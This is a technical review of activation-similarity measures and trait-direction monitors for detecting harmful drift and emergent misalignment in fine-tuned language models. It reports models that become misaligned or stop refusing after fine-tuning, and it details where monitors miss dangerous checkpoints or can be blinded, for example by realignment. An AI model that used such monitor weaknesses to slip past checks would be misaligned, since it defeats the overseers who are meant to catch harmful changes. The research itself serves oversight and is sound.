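Separately trained models do not share coordinates, so researchers often compare the shape of the whole set of activations instead of individual vectors. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the centred activations of the two models, with one row per input. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

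and the corresponding distance is 1 − CKA. Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over:

$$\min_{R}\ \lVert XR-Y\rVert_F$$

where $R$ can be any rotation or reflection. Another approach is to list the distances between every pair of inputs within each model and compare the two lists, for example by rank correlation. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is the most permissive of the common measures, because it only asks whether some linear transformation relates the two sets.

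| Measure | Changes it ignores |
|---|---|
| Cosine distance between matching vectors | Changes in a vector's length |
| CKA | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling, and a shift shared by all inputs |
| Procrustes distance after centring | Rotation, reflection, and a shift shared by all inputs |
| Rank correlation of pairwise cosine distances | Rotation, reflection, changes in length, and anything that keeps the distances in the same order |
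| CCA | Any invertible linear transformation, and a shift shared by all inputs |

In the example with two prompts, every measure in this table except the plain cosine shows no difference, because a reflection turns one model's points into the other's. Whether that is correct depends on the later layers. If the tested model's later layers are reflected too, the two models compute the same function. If they are the same as the reference model's, the tested model treats prompt A as the reference treats prompt B, and vice versa. Ignoring rotations and reflections is therefore sensible for separately trained models, but it can hide real changes in a lightly fine-tuned one, whose later layers still use the original coordinates.

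Measures that allow more flexible mappings also tend to be less discriminating. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025), they were worse at distinguishing regions of the human visual cortex.

The measures also weigh changes differently. Suppose activations vary along two directions, with a total squared length of 100 along one and 1 along the other. The tested model keeps the values along the strong direction but replaces those along the weak one with unrelated values of the same size. CKA is then 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999, so the CKA distance is 0.0001. The Procrustes distance is $\sqrt{2}$, or 14% of the length of $Y$. If the weak direction determines whether the model refuses a request, the CKA distance will barely reflect the change.

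Usama and Chang compared activations under different system prompts and checked whether such measures agree. The correlation between CKA and Procrustes was 0.99, but between CKA and the cosine of the flattened activations (all of them joined into one long vector) it was only 0.03, so we can infer almost nothing about the flattened cosine from a CKA result. They regard the cosine as a negative control because it does not capture how the inputs relate to one another. But their comparisons were within one model, where the coordinates match exactly, so the cosine measures something real that CKA does not.

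### Drift in 23 pairs of models

*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) proposes monitoring deployed models by comparing the pairwise distances between their activations for different prompts. The main test used 23 pairs of models, nearly all of them a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Each model processed four sets of 50 prompts, and Raju averaged the last layer's activations over the tokens of each prompt. The drift measure, called Shesha, is one minus the rank correlation between the two models' lists of pairwise cosine distances.

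Average drift was 25.1% by Shesha and 12.9% by CKA. The two percentages are on different scales, so they don't by themselves support Raju's conclusion that Shesha detects nearly twice as much change. When Raju added random noise to 16 language models, Shesha's readings were 1.5 to 1.7 times CKA's at every noise level, so most of the 1.96-fold difference isn't specific to instruction tuning. Llama is an exception, with a ratio above 5.

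Raju explains the gap partly by CKA's blindness to rotation. That explanation does not work for the drift measure, because rotating a model's activations leaves all its pairwise cosine distances unchanged. (The paper also defines a version of Shesha that splits the coordinates into halves, and that one does depend on rotation.)

One of the 23 pairs consists of Pythia-1B and a model trained separately on a deduplicated copy of the same data, rather than a base model and its instruction-tuned version. These two were the closest pair by CKA and Procrustes, and the second closest by Shesha, at 10.6% apart. Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned descendant were 34.9% apart. Similar activations are therefore poor evidence that one model descends from another.

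Procrustes drift is lower than CKA drift for all 11 pairs up to 1.1 billion weights and higher for all 12 larger pairs. For example, Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2-1.5B have nearly the same CKA drift (4.9% and 5.0%), but their Procrustes drift is 2.9% and 22.3%. This sharp split by size suggests that the two groups were processed differently, so I would not rely on comparisons of Procrustes drift between them.

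### False alarms under random noise

Raju tested whether drift predicts a loss of ability by adding increasing amounts of noise to 26 sentence embedding models and measuring their accuracy at classifying sentiment. All three measures predicted the loss about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.927 for Shesha, 0.937 for CKA and 0.935 for Procrustes.

Raju nevertheless recommends Shesha, because Procrustes raised many more false alarms when accuracy had fallen by less than 1%. The main text reports false alarms in 44% of these stable cases for Procrustes and 7.3% for Shesha and CKA, without naming the data. The caption of the accompanying chart gives 38.7% for Procrustes and 6.5% for Shesha, from 124 observations of models with LoRA perturbations. The text and caption probably describe different sets of cases, since the percentages in the text would fit 18 and 3 cases out of 41, and those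 in the caption 48 and 8 out of 124.

The threshold may explain most of the difference. The table shows some of the results for the embedding models.

| Noise level | Loss of accuracy | Shesha | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| 0.04 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 6.1% |
| 0.10 | 0.4% | 5.4% | 3.9% | 15.4% |
| 0.20 | 2.8% | 20.8% | 17.1% | 31.5% |

When the noise doubles from 0.02 to 0.04, the Procrustes drift also doubles, while the Shesha drift quadruples from a much lower level. Usama and Chang prove that for small changes, 1 − CKA grows no faster than the square of the change. The 5% alarm threshold that Raju uses is therefore much stricter for Procrustes than for the other measures. With a 15% threshold, Procrustes would trigger an alarm at about the same noise level as Shesha does at 5%.

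AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, was almost equal for the measures on the LoRA perturbations, at 0.990 for Shesha, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA. With the false positive rate fixed at 5%, Shesha detected 90.2% of the degraded cases and Procrustes detected 85.4%. Shesha's advantage here is much smaller than a sixfold difference in false alarms.

Random noise is a poor substitute for harmful training. Noise damages everything a model does, so any measure that rises with noise will correlate strongly with any score that falls with it. Harmful training can leave most abilities intact, as Chen and colleagues' experiments with Qwen suggest. A model that has learned to give bad medical advice may still classify film reviews well. Raju's other perturbations were compression to fewer bits and LoRA updates defined by their rank and initial size, and none of the experiments trained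 a model on harmful data.

Intended changes can also set off a drift alarm. The smallest Shesha drift among the 23 pairs was 10.3%, so an alarm set at 5% would have gone off for every pair, including all the ordinary instruction-tuned models.

### Nearly identical outputs, different activations

Two models can give almost the same predictions and still have very different activations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove this for the last layer of a broad class of models that includes language models. Let $f(x)$ be the model's final vector for input $x$, with $M$ coordinates, and let $g(y)$ be the vector that the output matrix holds for token $y$. The logit of the token is $f(x)\cdot g(y)$, so

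$$\log\frac{p(y|x)}{p(y_0|x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big)$$

for any fixed token $y_0$. If two models give exactly the same probabilities, the left-hand side is the same for both. Choosing $M$ tokens whose difference vectors are linearly independent gives $M$ equations, which determine $f(x)$ completely. The two models' final vectors must then be related by one invertible linear transformation. This requires both the final vectors and the token vectors to span the whole space.

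The theorem shows that two models can have nearly the same probabilities, as measured by KL divergence, even though their final vectors are far from any linear relation. Such pairs exist however small we require the divergence to be.

The construction works in two dimensions. In one model, four tokens have vectors of length $\rho$ that point north, east, south and west. Each of four inputs has a final vector of length 1 that points towards its correct token, so the correct token gets a logit of $\rho$, its two neighbours get 0, and the opposite token gets $-\rho$. In the other model, the vectors of the second and third tokens are swapped, and so are the final vectors of their inputs. The correct token still gets a logit of $\rho$ for every input, so the two models differ only in which wrong token is least likely.

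As $\rho$ grows, that disagreement matters less and less to the KL divergence, which is

$$\frac{\rho\,(1-e^{-\rho})}{e^{\rho}+2+e^{-\rho}}$$

With $\rho = 3$, each model gives the correct token a probability of 0.91 and the divergence is 0.13. With $\rho = 10$, the probability is 0.9999 and the divergence is 0.0005. The final vectors do not change with $\rho$. In one model, the first and third inputs point in opposite directions, and in the other they are at right angles, so no linear transformation can turn one arrangement into the other. The CKA between the two models is 0.5 for every value of $\rho$.

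Nielsen and colleagues state four conditions for the general case. First, all token vectors have the same length $\rho$. Second, each input's final vector is closer in angle to one token than to any other, and within 90 degrees of it. Third, the final vectors for a given input have the same length in both models. Fourth, those vectors make the same angle with the most likely token in both models. The vocabulary must also have at least $M+1$ tokens, as language models such as GPT-2 easily do. In their simulation, raising $\rho$ from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the models stayed at about 0.001, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relation.

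The theorem shows that such pairs exist, but not that training produces them. The researchers found a similar rearrangement in two image classifiers trained on the same data. One placed images of trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The classifiers performed equally well, but the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their outputs were far from identical. The theorem also covers only the last layer. Light fine-tuning seems unlikely to rearrange a model's token vectors this way, so the result matters more for comparisons between separately trained models.

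The same paper has a positive result for a different output distance, which compares log probabilities instead of probabilities. Its main term is

$$\max_y \sqrt{\text{Var}_x\!\left[\frac{\log p(y|x)}{\psi(y)}-\frac{\log p'(y|x)}{\psi'(y)}\right]}$$

where $\psi(y)$ is the standard deviation, over inputs, of $\log p(y|x)-\log p(y_0|x)$, and $\psi'(y)$ is the same for the other model. A token whose probability changes from one in a million to one in a billion hardly affects the KL divergence, but it can affect this distance a great deal. If the distance is at most $\epsilon$, and some technical conditions hold, the dissimilarity between the final vectors is at most $2M\epsilon$ on a scale where 0 means a match. With $M = 4{,}096$, this limit says something only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.00012. In small synthetic experiments, wider networks were closer by this distance and also had more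 similar final vectors.

A follow-up by the same group gives a simpler guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, show that models with similar logits must have nearly linearly related final vectors. In the four-token example, the squared distance between the logits is $2\rho^2$, so it grows from 18 to 200 while the KL divergence shrinks. KL divergence gives a guarantee of its own if every token's probability is at least some minimum $\tau$:

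$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,D$$

where $D$ is the average KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the factor in front of $D$ is at least 23 million. A divergence of 0.001 would guarantee only that the squared logit distance is below about 23,000.

The researchers trained student models to imitate a teacher's outputs. Students trained to minimise KL divergence could match the teacher's predictions but lose concepts that a simple linear classifier could read from the teacher's final vectors. A monitor that reads such concepts may therefore stop working on a model whose outputs look the same.

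Networks with similar activations can also compute different functions. For instance, two networks can have identical hidden activations but opposite output weights. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) found that two-layer linear networks can have similar activations and different functions, or different activations and similar functions. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that models with very similar activations almost always had similar accuracy, and that models with dissimilar activations often did too. Both papers can be right if accuracy in the second paper depends on what a suitable output layer could extract from the activations, not on what the network's own output layer does with them.

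### Activations that move while refusals stay flat

Malhotra and colleagues observed something like this gap during ordinary training. They used LoRA to fine-tune three base models (TinyLlama-1.1B, Gemma-3-1B and Mistral-7B) and one model that was already instruction-tuned (Phi-3-mini). They trained on the preferred answers from a public dataset of conversations, using helpful answers, harmless answers or a mixture.

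In one study, researchers treated the last-token activations for a set of prompts at each checkpoint as a cloud of points and described its shape with persistent homology. This method connects all points closer together than some distance, gradually increases that distance, and records when clusters merge and when loops appear and disappear. As with the other methods based on pairwise distances, rotating the points does not change the result. Most of the change in shape came early in training.

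In the three base models, the refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed at about 2 to 3%. In Phi-3-mini it rose to between 8% and 40%, depending on the training data. A tester who counted only refusals would have seen no change in the base models, although their activations had reorganised substantially.

But refusals are a coarse measure of behaviour. The researchers counted them on 60 prompts, so a rate of 2 to 3% means one or two refusals. When they compared next-token probabilities between checkpoints, they found that the outputs had changed too. Nine runs had checkpoints every five steps. In five of them, the activations changed fastest one checkpoint before the outputs did, and in the other four, both changed fastest at the same checkpoint. The activations therefore gave at most a very short warning, and a tester with access to token probabilities would have noticed the change at almost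 the same time.

The researchers also could tell little from the early change about what the models were learning. They repeated the runs with three random seeds for each base model, and during this early change they could not distinguish training on helpful answers from training on harmless ones (p-values of 0.92 or higher).

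## Telling harmful change from harmless change

Distance from the reference can reveal harmful training only if such training moves a model farther than harmless training does. Almost any update moves a model somewhat, so a tester first has to measure the distances between models that differ only in harmless ways. These distances make up the noise floor, and a useful threshold has to lie above it.

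### Where to set the threshold

Parekh's CANARY sets the alarm threshold at the average distance of harmless models from the baseline plus two standard deviations. If harmless distances follow a normal distribution, this rule flags 2.3% of harmless models when the true average and standard deviation are known, and about 7% on average when both are estimated from five models. A simpler rule, which works for any distribution, is to use the largest distance among $n$ harmless models as the threshold. If the next harmless model comes from the same process, it has a 1 in $n+1$ chance of exceeding that threshold, so a false positive rate of 5% requires 19 harmless models.

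Both rules depend on the harmless models used for calibration being similar to the ones the tester will check later. Copies trained on the same data with different random seeds give the smallest distances, so a threshold based only on them would probably flag every ordinary fine-tune on a new subject.

The choice of seed still limits precision, however good the measurement is. Kaplan measured differences between seeds of up to about 20% of the full shift, compared with 1 to 3% from choosing different test prompts, so error bars based on the prompts alone would be far too narrow. The seed can also affect how harmful a model becomes. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a Llama model with about a billion weights scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness after the same training, depending on the seed.

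Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory, seems to cause much less movement. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) reports an activation reading for harmful content of 5.67 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 16 bits and 5.42 at 4 bits. That 4.4% drop was the largest for any concept tested. Dolphin-2.9, which the method rates as critical, scored 1.32 at both precisions. The thresholds are less convincing than the readings, because the researchers set them at the midpoints between groups of models and then tested them on the same 14 models. As they point out, the perfect classification rate therefore doesn't estimate how well the method would do on a new model.

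Whether a weight update looks different from random noise can also depend on an arbitrary cutoff. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) measured the share of singular values that exceeded a given fraction of the largest one, using Qwen2.5-0.5B. With a cutoff of 1%, the share was 0.973 for a fine-tuning update and 0.996 for random noise, so the update looked like noise. With a cutoff of 10%, the shares were 0.787 and 0.964, a wider gap.

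### Benign data can do harm

Benign fine-tunes are the most realistic source of a noise floor, but benign training data doesn't guarantee a harmless change. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained 138 versions of eight chat models on ordinary instructions, programming tasks, school mathematics and medical exam questions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses to explain how to rob a bank. A version trained for 200 steps on the Alpaca instructions began to write a plan, while one trained for 200 steps on mathematics problems still refused.

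The outcome depended on the seed as well as the dataset. Three runs that differed only in their seed had compliance rates a median of 5 points apart, and in one case 26 points apart. In 4 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, only some seeds crossed the 10-point line. A tester who counts every benign fine-tune as harmless will include models with weakened refusals in the noise floor and set the threshold too high. Testing each model's behaviour before using it for calibration is safer.

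Cao and colleagues found that activations had shifted even in fine-tuned models that kept refusing harmful requests. They measured the shift as a fraction of the gap between the average harmful and the average harmless request. At the last token of the request, the median shift was 0.31 in models that kept refusing and 0.54 in those whose refusals had weakened. At the last token before the answer, it was 0.84 in models that kept refusing. A distance of zero is therefore not a realistic standard for a harmless fine-tune at either position.

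### Monitors that go out of date

Many monitors read activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained on one model and then left unchanged. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested whether probes still work after routine updates. The probes were trained on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, or requests that a model should refuse. Duan applied them to quantised and fine-tuned versions of the same models, testing 2,520 combinations of model, task, update, layer and probe.

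| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three kinds | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA trained on a quantised model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

This supports treating quantisation as part of the noise floor and fine-tuning as a reason to recheck the monitor. The percentages depend on the tasks, though. Probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separate requests the model should refuse from safe ones that look similar.

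New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so in most cases the information was still there but the old probe could no longer read it. Suppose a probe reads the first coordinate of an activation vector, and fine-tuning rotates every vector by 90 degrees. The information is now in the second coordinate, and the probe does no better than chance. One can estimate the rotation by running both models on the same unlabelled prompts, then undo it before applying the probe. Duan selected 111 failed cases for repair, and realigning the activations without labels repaired all of them.

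Realignment suits a monitor that classifies inputs, but it could hide changes in the model from a monitor meant to detect them. If harmful training shifts all the activations in a consistent way, realignment will undo that shift and remove the evidence of the change.

Where a probe reads the activations matters as well. Cao and colleagues trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model, then froze them. They measured separation by

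$$d' = \frac{\text{mean score of harmful requests} - \text{mean score of harmless requests}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

and divided the fine-tuned model's value by the original's. At the last token of the request, the ratio was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, the median was 0.87 in models that kept refusing and 0.38 in models that had weakened. In the weakened models, the gap between the two averages shrank to 0.53 of its original size and the scores spread out by a factor of 1.30, which would give a ratio of about 0.41.

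A probe on the models could still identify harmful requests, but the models refused less often. For each of the eight original models, every fine-tune that had weakened had a lower ratio than every one that had not. But a single cutoff for all models would fail. Some fine-tunes of Qwen3-32B had clearly weakened at ratios of 0.57 to 0.76, while five fine-tunes of Gemma-3-12B had lower ratios, from 0.42 to 0.50, and their compliance rose by at most 8 points.

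Duan's probes read the end of the formatted prompt, where Cao and colleagues saw the most change. This may partly explain why a third of the probes for harmful requests had large drops. The choice of requests also matters, since on requests from sources not used to train the probes, the median ratio at the request itself fell to 0.84 in the weakened models.

### From distance to direction

A plain distance counts movement in every direction equally. Suppose three fine-tunes shift a model's average activation by (5, 0), (0, 5) and (0, −5). All three have moved a distance of 5. If the second coordinate represents a tendency to deceive, the first model is as deceptive as before, the second is more deceptive and the third is less.

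Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced a way to find such directions in 2025, which they called persona vectors. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, explains, the procedure starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language. One collects activations while the model shows the trait and while it does not, and subtracts the averages:

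$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{no trait}}$$

To monitor fine-tuning, one projects the average shift between the two models onto this vector:

$$\text{drift along the trait} = (\bar h_{\text{tested}} - \bar h_{\text{reference}}) \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Unlike a distance, the result has a sign. It also ignores all movement perpendicular to the trait, which is usually most of the movement.

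A harmful change can look small in the activations. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three versions of Qwen2.5-3B on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and the models gave misaligned answers to 27 to 35% of unrelated questions. At the layer they chose for closer study, the cosine between the activations and each model's misalignment direction rose by only 0.073 to 0.087.

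A direction built from examples can capture more than the trait it is named after. For instance, if the deceptive answers in the examples are also shorter than the honest ones, the direction will partly measure length.

### Seven traits and 468 checkpoints

Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor for emergent misalignment from seven such directions, one each for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it, and paired each prompt with 30 questions. They took the activations at the last input token in one layer, subtracted the average under the discouraging prompts from the average under the encouraging ones, and scaled the result to length 1.

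These directions come from the original model and stay fixed. During fine-tuning, the researchers saved a checkpoint every ten steps, ran it on 115 neutral prompts and averaged the activations. For checkpoint $k$ and trait direction $d_t$, the drift is

$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \big(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}\big)\cdot d_t$$

The seven values form the drift vector. The researchers divided this vector by the length of the original model's average activation because typical activation size differed about 80-fold between models.

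The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model had its own monitor, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the drift vector. The calibration data came from training on insecure code, a partly harmful set of requests, bad medical advice and mathematics problems. The test used three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences that were meant to cause misalignment but did not. There were three seeds for each model and dataset and 13 checkpoints per run, for a total of 468 test checkpoints. The 217 checkpoints with more than 6% misaligned answers counted as dangerous.

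The researchers also trained monitors on simpler measurements, including the size of the LoRA update, the Euclidean distance between average activations, and a persona vector for evil. The table shows the version of each that had the best results, except for the persona vector, where it shows the version chosen during calibration.

| What the monitor reads | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
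|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the LoRA update, one total | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |
| Size of the LoRA update, layer by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Activation distance | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |

Total weight distance did worst and missed half of the dangerous checkpoints. Flagging checkpoints at random half the time or more would have missed fewer, but with many more false alarms. Activation distance has the second-highest AUROC in the table, yet it missed almost a quarter of the dangerous checkpoints. The miss rate depends on the alarm threshold, which does not affect AUROC. Of the 52 misses, 27 came from Llama models trained on subtle misinformation, so a threshold learned from some datasets did not work well on another.

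The choice of directions mattered more than their number. The monitor missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints when it used seven properties of style and content, such as humour and formality, in place of the seven traits. It missed 43.9% with seven random directions and 2.8% with the honesty direction alone. The most useful traits differed greatly from one model to another, so honesty may not be the right choice for every model.

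The advantage of the seven traits also depends on the prediction method. With a linear model in place of the random forest, the monitor missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of safe ones. Its AUROC was 0.936, lower than the AUROC of activation distance with a random forest. With gradient boosting, another method based on decision trees, the monitor missed 2.3% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 11.6% of safe ones. The calibration data gave no clear reason to prefer the random forest, so its low false positive rate may be partly luck.

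The safe test checkpoints were also fairly easy to classify. By my count, 156 of the 251 came from the runs on number sequences, which barely moved the models. The others were early checkpoints from runs whose models later became dangerous. A distance will look specific if most of the harmless models have hardly changed. A fair test therefore needs harmless training that moves the model a long way.

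### The same prompts with harmless answers

Nghiem and colleagues ran such a test with a dataset of reckless advice about extreme sports. GPT-4o wrote a safety-conscious answer to each prompt, and the researchers trained versions of each model on either the reckless or the safe answers, with the same prompts and settings. After training, the versions trained on reckless answers gave misaligned answers 7.4 to 26.4% of the time, and those trained on safe answers did so less than 0.5% of the time.

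Measured by the length of the seven-trait vector, safe training produced 72% as much drift as reckless training in Llama and 65% as much in Qwen. Within each model, the harmful version moved farther, so the premise holds to that extent. But the gap was small enough that somewhat longer harmless training might have closed it. Thresholds also don't transfer between models. The safe Llama versions drifted by an average of about 0.41 times the size of the original activations, farther than the reckless versions of Mistral (0.23), Qwen (0.28) or Gemma (0.39).

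The pattern of drift across the seven traits was more informative than the overall size of the drift. Without refitting, the original monitors missed 6 of the 96 dangerous checkpoints in this experiment and flagged 2 of the 216 safe ones, but they missed 4 of the 8 dangerous Qwen checkpoints. All six misses had misalignment rates between 6.1 and 8.3%, just above the threshold for counting as dangerous. Each rate comes from at most 72 answers, so a single answer can decide which side of the threshold a checkpoint falls on. For example, a fifth misaligned answer out of 72 raises the rate from 5.6% to 6.9%, which crosses it.

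Longer training is another source of harmless drift. In a 626-step run on Alpaca, misalignment stayed low throughout, but an alarm based only on movement along the main axis of drift still flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. The researchers then added the step number and the drift per step to the alarm's inputs, and included a long benign run in the calibration. The revised alarm flagged none of the Alpaca checkpoints for three models and 2.8% for Gemma, and it still caught every dangerous checkpoint in an equally long run on financial advice. Using all seven traits did not help here, and one version that used the traits and the step number flagged 95% of Llama's harmless checkpoints.

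Even a direction labelled with a harmful trait can respond to harmless training. In Kaplan's experiment, which used Nghiem and colleagues' code, training on correct medical advice shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading, and harmful advice added a further shift only about half as large. If both shifts were in the same direction, harmless training accounted for about two thirds of the total. A tester who compared the harmful model only with the original would have attributed the whole shift to bad advice. Kaplan therefore recommends comparing against a matched version trained without the suspect data. A company that controls the training can do this, but an outsider who receives a finished model usually can't.

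### If one checkpoint in a hundred is dangerous

Almost half of the test checkpoints were dangerous. Dangerous checkpoints are probably much rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of alarms would be false there, even if the monitor's error rates stayed the same.

Suppose a company checks 10,000 checkpoints, of which 100 are dangerous. The seven-trait monitor catches about 98 of those and misses 2. It also flags 2.0% of the 9,900 safe checkpoints, which is 198 false alarms. Of the 296 alarms, 98 are correct:

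$$\frac{98}{98 + 198} \approx 33\%$$

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on the false positive rate. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is 0.4% to 4.4%, so the share could be anywhere from about 71% down to 18%. With gradient boosting instead of a random forest, it would be 8%.

For the other monitors in the table, the same calculation gives 28% for activation distance, 7% for the layer-by-layer LoRA norm, 4% for the persona vector and 3% for the total LoRA norm. An alarm from activation distance would be almost as trustworthy as one from the seven traits, but activation distance would miss 24 dangerous checkpoints, compared with 2 for the seven traits.

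A monitor can save a lot of work even if two out of three of its alarms are false, because the company would have to test the behaviour of only 296 checkpoints instead of 10,000. But it would be a mistake to reject a model on an alarm alone.

The calculation treats checkpoints as separate cases, but in practice they come in runs. All five false alarms in the main test occurred in runs that later became dangerous, so they could be considered early warnings. None occurred in the 12 runs that stayed safe, but 12 runs are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if 22% of safe runs caused an alarm, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 12.

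### When the calibration no longer fits

The alarm came before the misalignment rate crossed 6% in only four of the 24 dangerous runs. It came at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four, so the median lead time was zero. The monitor's main advantage over behavioural tests is that it costs less, because it doesn't require generating answers or paying for another model to judge them.

Changes in the training method cause more serious problems. Nghiem and colleagues applied monitors calibrated on LoRA to fully fine-tuned models. The seven-trait monitors missed 21.5% to 31.2% of dangerous checkpoints, depending on the prediction method, although the AUROC was still 0.92 or higher. Drift built up over about 60 steps with LoRA but levelled off within 10 steps of full fine-tuning, so a given amount of drift no longer corresponded to the same amount of misalignment. Lowering the random forest's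 threshold from 6% to 3.5% reduced its misses from 21.7% to 8.9%. But the researchers needed the true labels to find that threshold, and a tester who had those labels would not need the monitor.

The random forest transferred unpredictably to other models. Without recalibration, it caught every dangerous checkpoint of Phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights, but missed every one from the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5. Calibrating it on Qwen runs reduced the share it missed to 16.4%.

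The monitor's calibration data also needs to include dangerous examples. When the researchers removed all the harmful-advice datasets from the calibration, the monitor still missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in the runs on advice. When they also removed the extreme sports data, it missed 68%, because three of the four models then had few or no dangerous checkpoints left in the calibration. The fourth, Mistral, had plenty from other datasets, and its monitor missed only 1.9%. Harmless fine-tunes alone can set a noise floor and show that a model has moved unusually far, but they give no evidence of which movements are dangerous.

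The method fails if the starting model is already misaligned. In these runs, the original monitor raised no alarms, so it missed every dangerous checkpoint. Recalibration didn't solve the problem, because with the limit for danger at 10% misaligned answers, the new monitor flagged every safe checkpoint as well. The drift vector measures movement since the start of training, but a model that starts out misaligned can be dangerous without moving.

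### Directions in weight space

The layer-by-layer LoRA norm did much better than the total, which suggests that the weights hold some information about harm that a single distance discards. Projecting a weight update onto a direction might recover more of it, as projection does for activations. Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger proposed a way to do this in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*. They fine-tune one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, and subtract the weights:

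$$w = \theta_{+} - \theta_{-}$$

The direction $w$ is the difference between the weights of two copies of a model, so what the copies share, such as the format of their answers, largely cancels. Adding a multiple of $w$ to a model's weights strengthens the behaviour, and subtracting it weakens the behaviour. To check a suspect fine-tune, one computes the cosine between its update, $\theta_{\text{tested}} - \theta_{\text{reference}}$, and a direction $w$ for evil behaviour. This may detect emergent misalignment, though Kaplan describes the evidence as preliminary.

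Cosines between weight updates are usually small, so they need their own noise floor. Two random updates of 10 million numbers each typically have a cosine of about 0.0003. A cosine of 0.02 would be far above chance, even though the two updates would be only about one degree from perpendicular.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) shows that a value above chance does not necessarily indicate harm. Nadaf measured how much Qwen2.5-14B preferred misaligned answers to aligned ones and computed the gradient of this preference, the direction in weight space that increases it fastest. Nadaf then compared that gradient with several updates.

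| Update | Cosine with the misalignment gradient |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.000003 |
| First training step on insecure code | 0.0192 |
| First training step on harmless chat | 0.0233 |
| First step on insecure code with the link between prompt and answer destroyed | 0.0316 |
| Complete updates of three misaligned models | about 0.003 to 0.004 |

The last row follows from Nadaf's statement that these updates scored five to seven times lower than the first step on insecure code. An alarm based on this cosine would trigger on harmless chat before it triggered on any of the three misaligned models.

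This result is evidence against using the gradient as a detector, but weaker evidence against Fierro and Roger's method. The gradient predicts the effect of a tiny step from the original model, but the three models had taken many steps. The effect of an update also depends on its length. Even by the gradient's linear estimate, an update 100 times as long with one-sixth the cosine would raise the preference about 17 times as much. Fierro and Roger's direction comes from completed fine-tunes, so it may fit other completed fine-tunes better. A direct test would apply their method to matched harmful and harmless updates, a comparison Nghiem and colleagues made with activations.

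In Nadaf's other experiments, a set of directions for reckless and careful speakers, taken from the original model, controlled emergent misalignment. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, though the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data. Removing them from the weight gradient instead made no difference, with rates of 26.6 and 26.7%. These results come from a single model, but they are a reason to look for trait directions first in activations rather than weights.

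Researchers have also looked for a signature in the path that the weights take during training. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, took the LoRA vector $v_t$ at step $t$ and compared the movement before and after it:

$$\cos\big(v_{t+5}-v_t,\; v_{t-5}-v_t\big)$$

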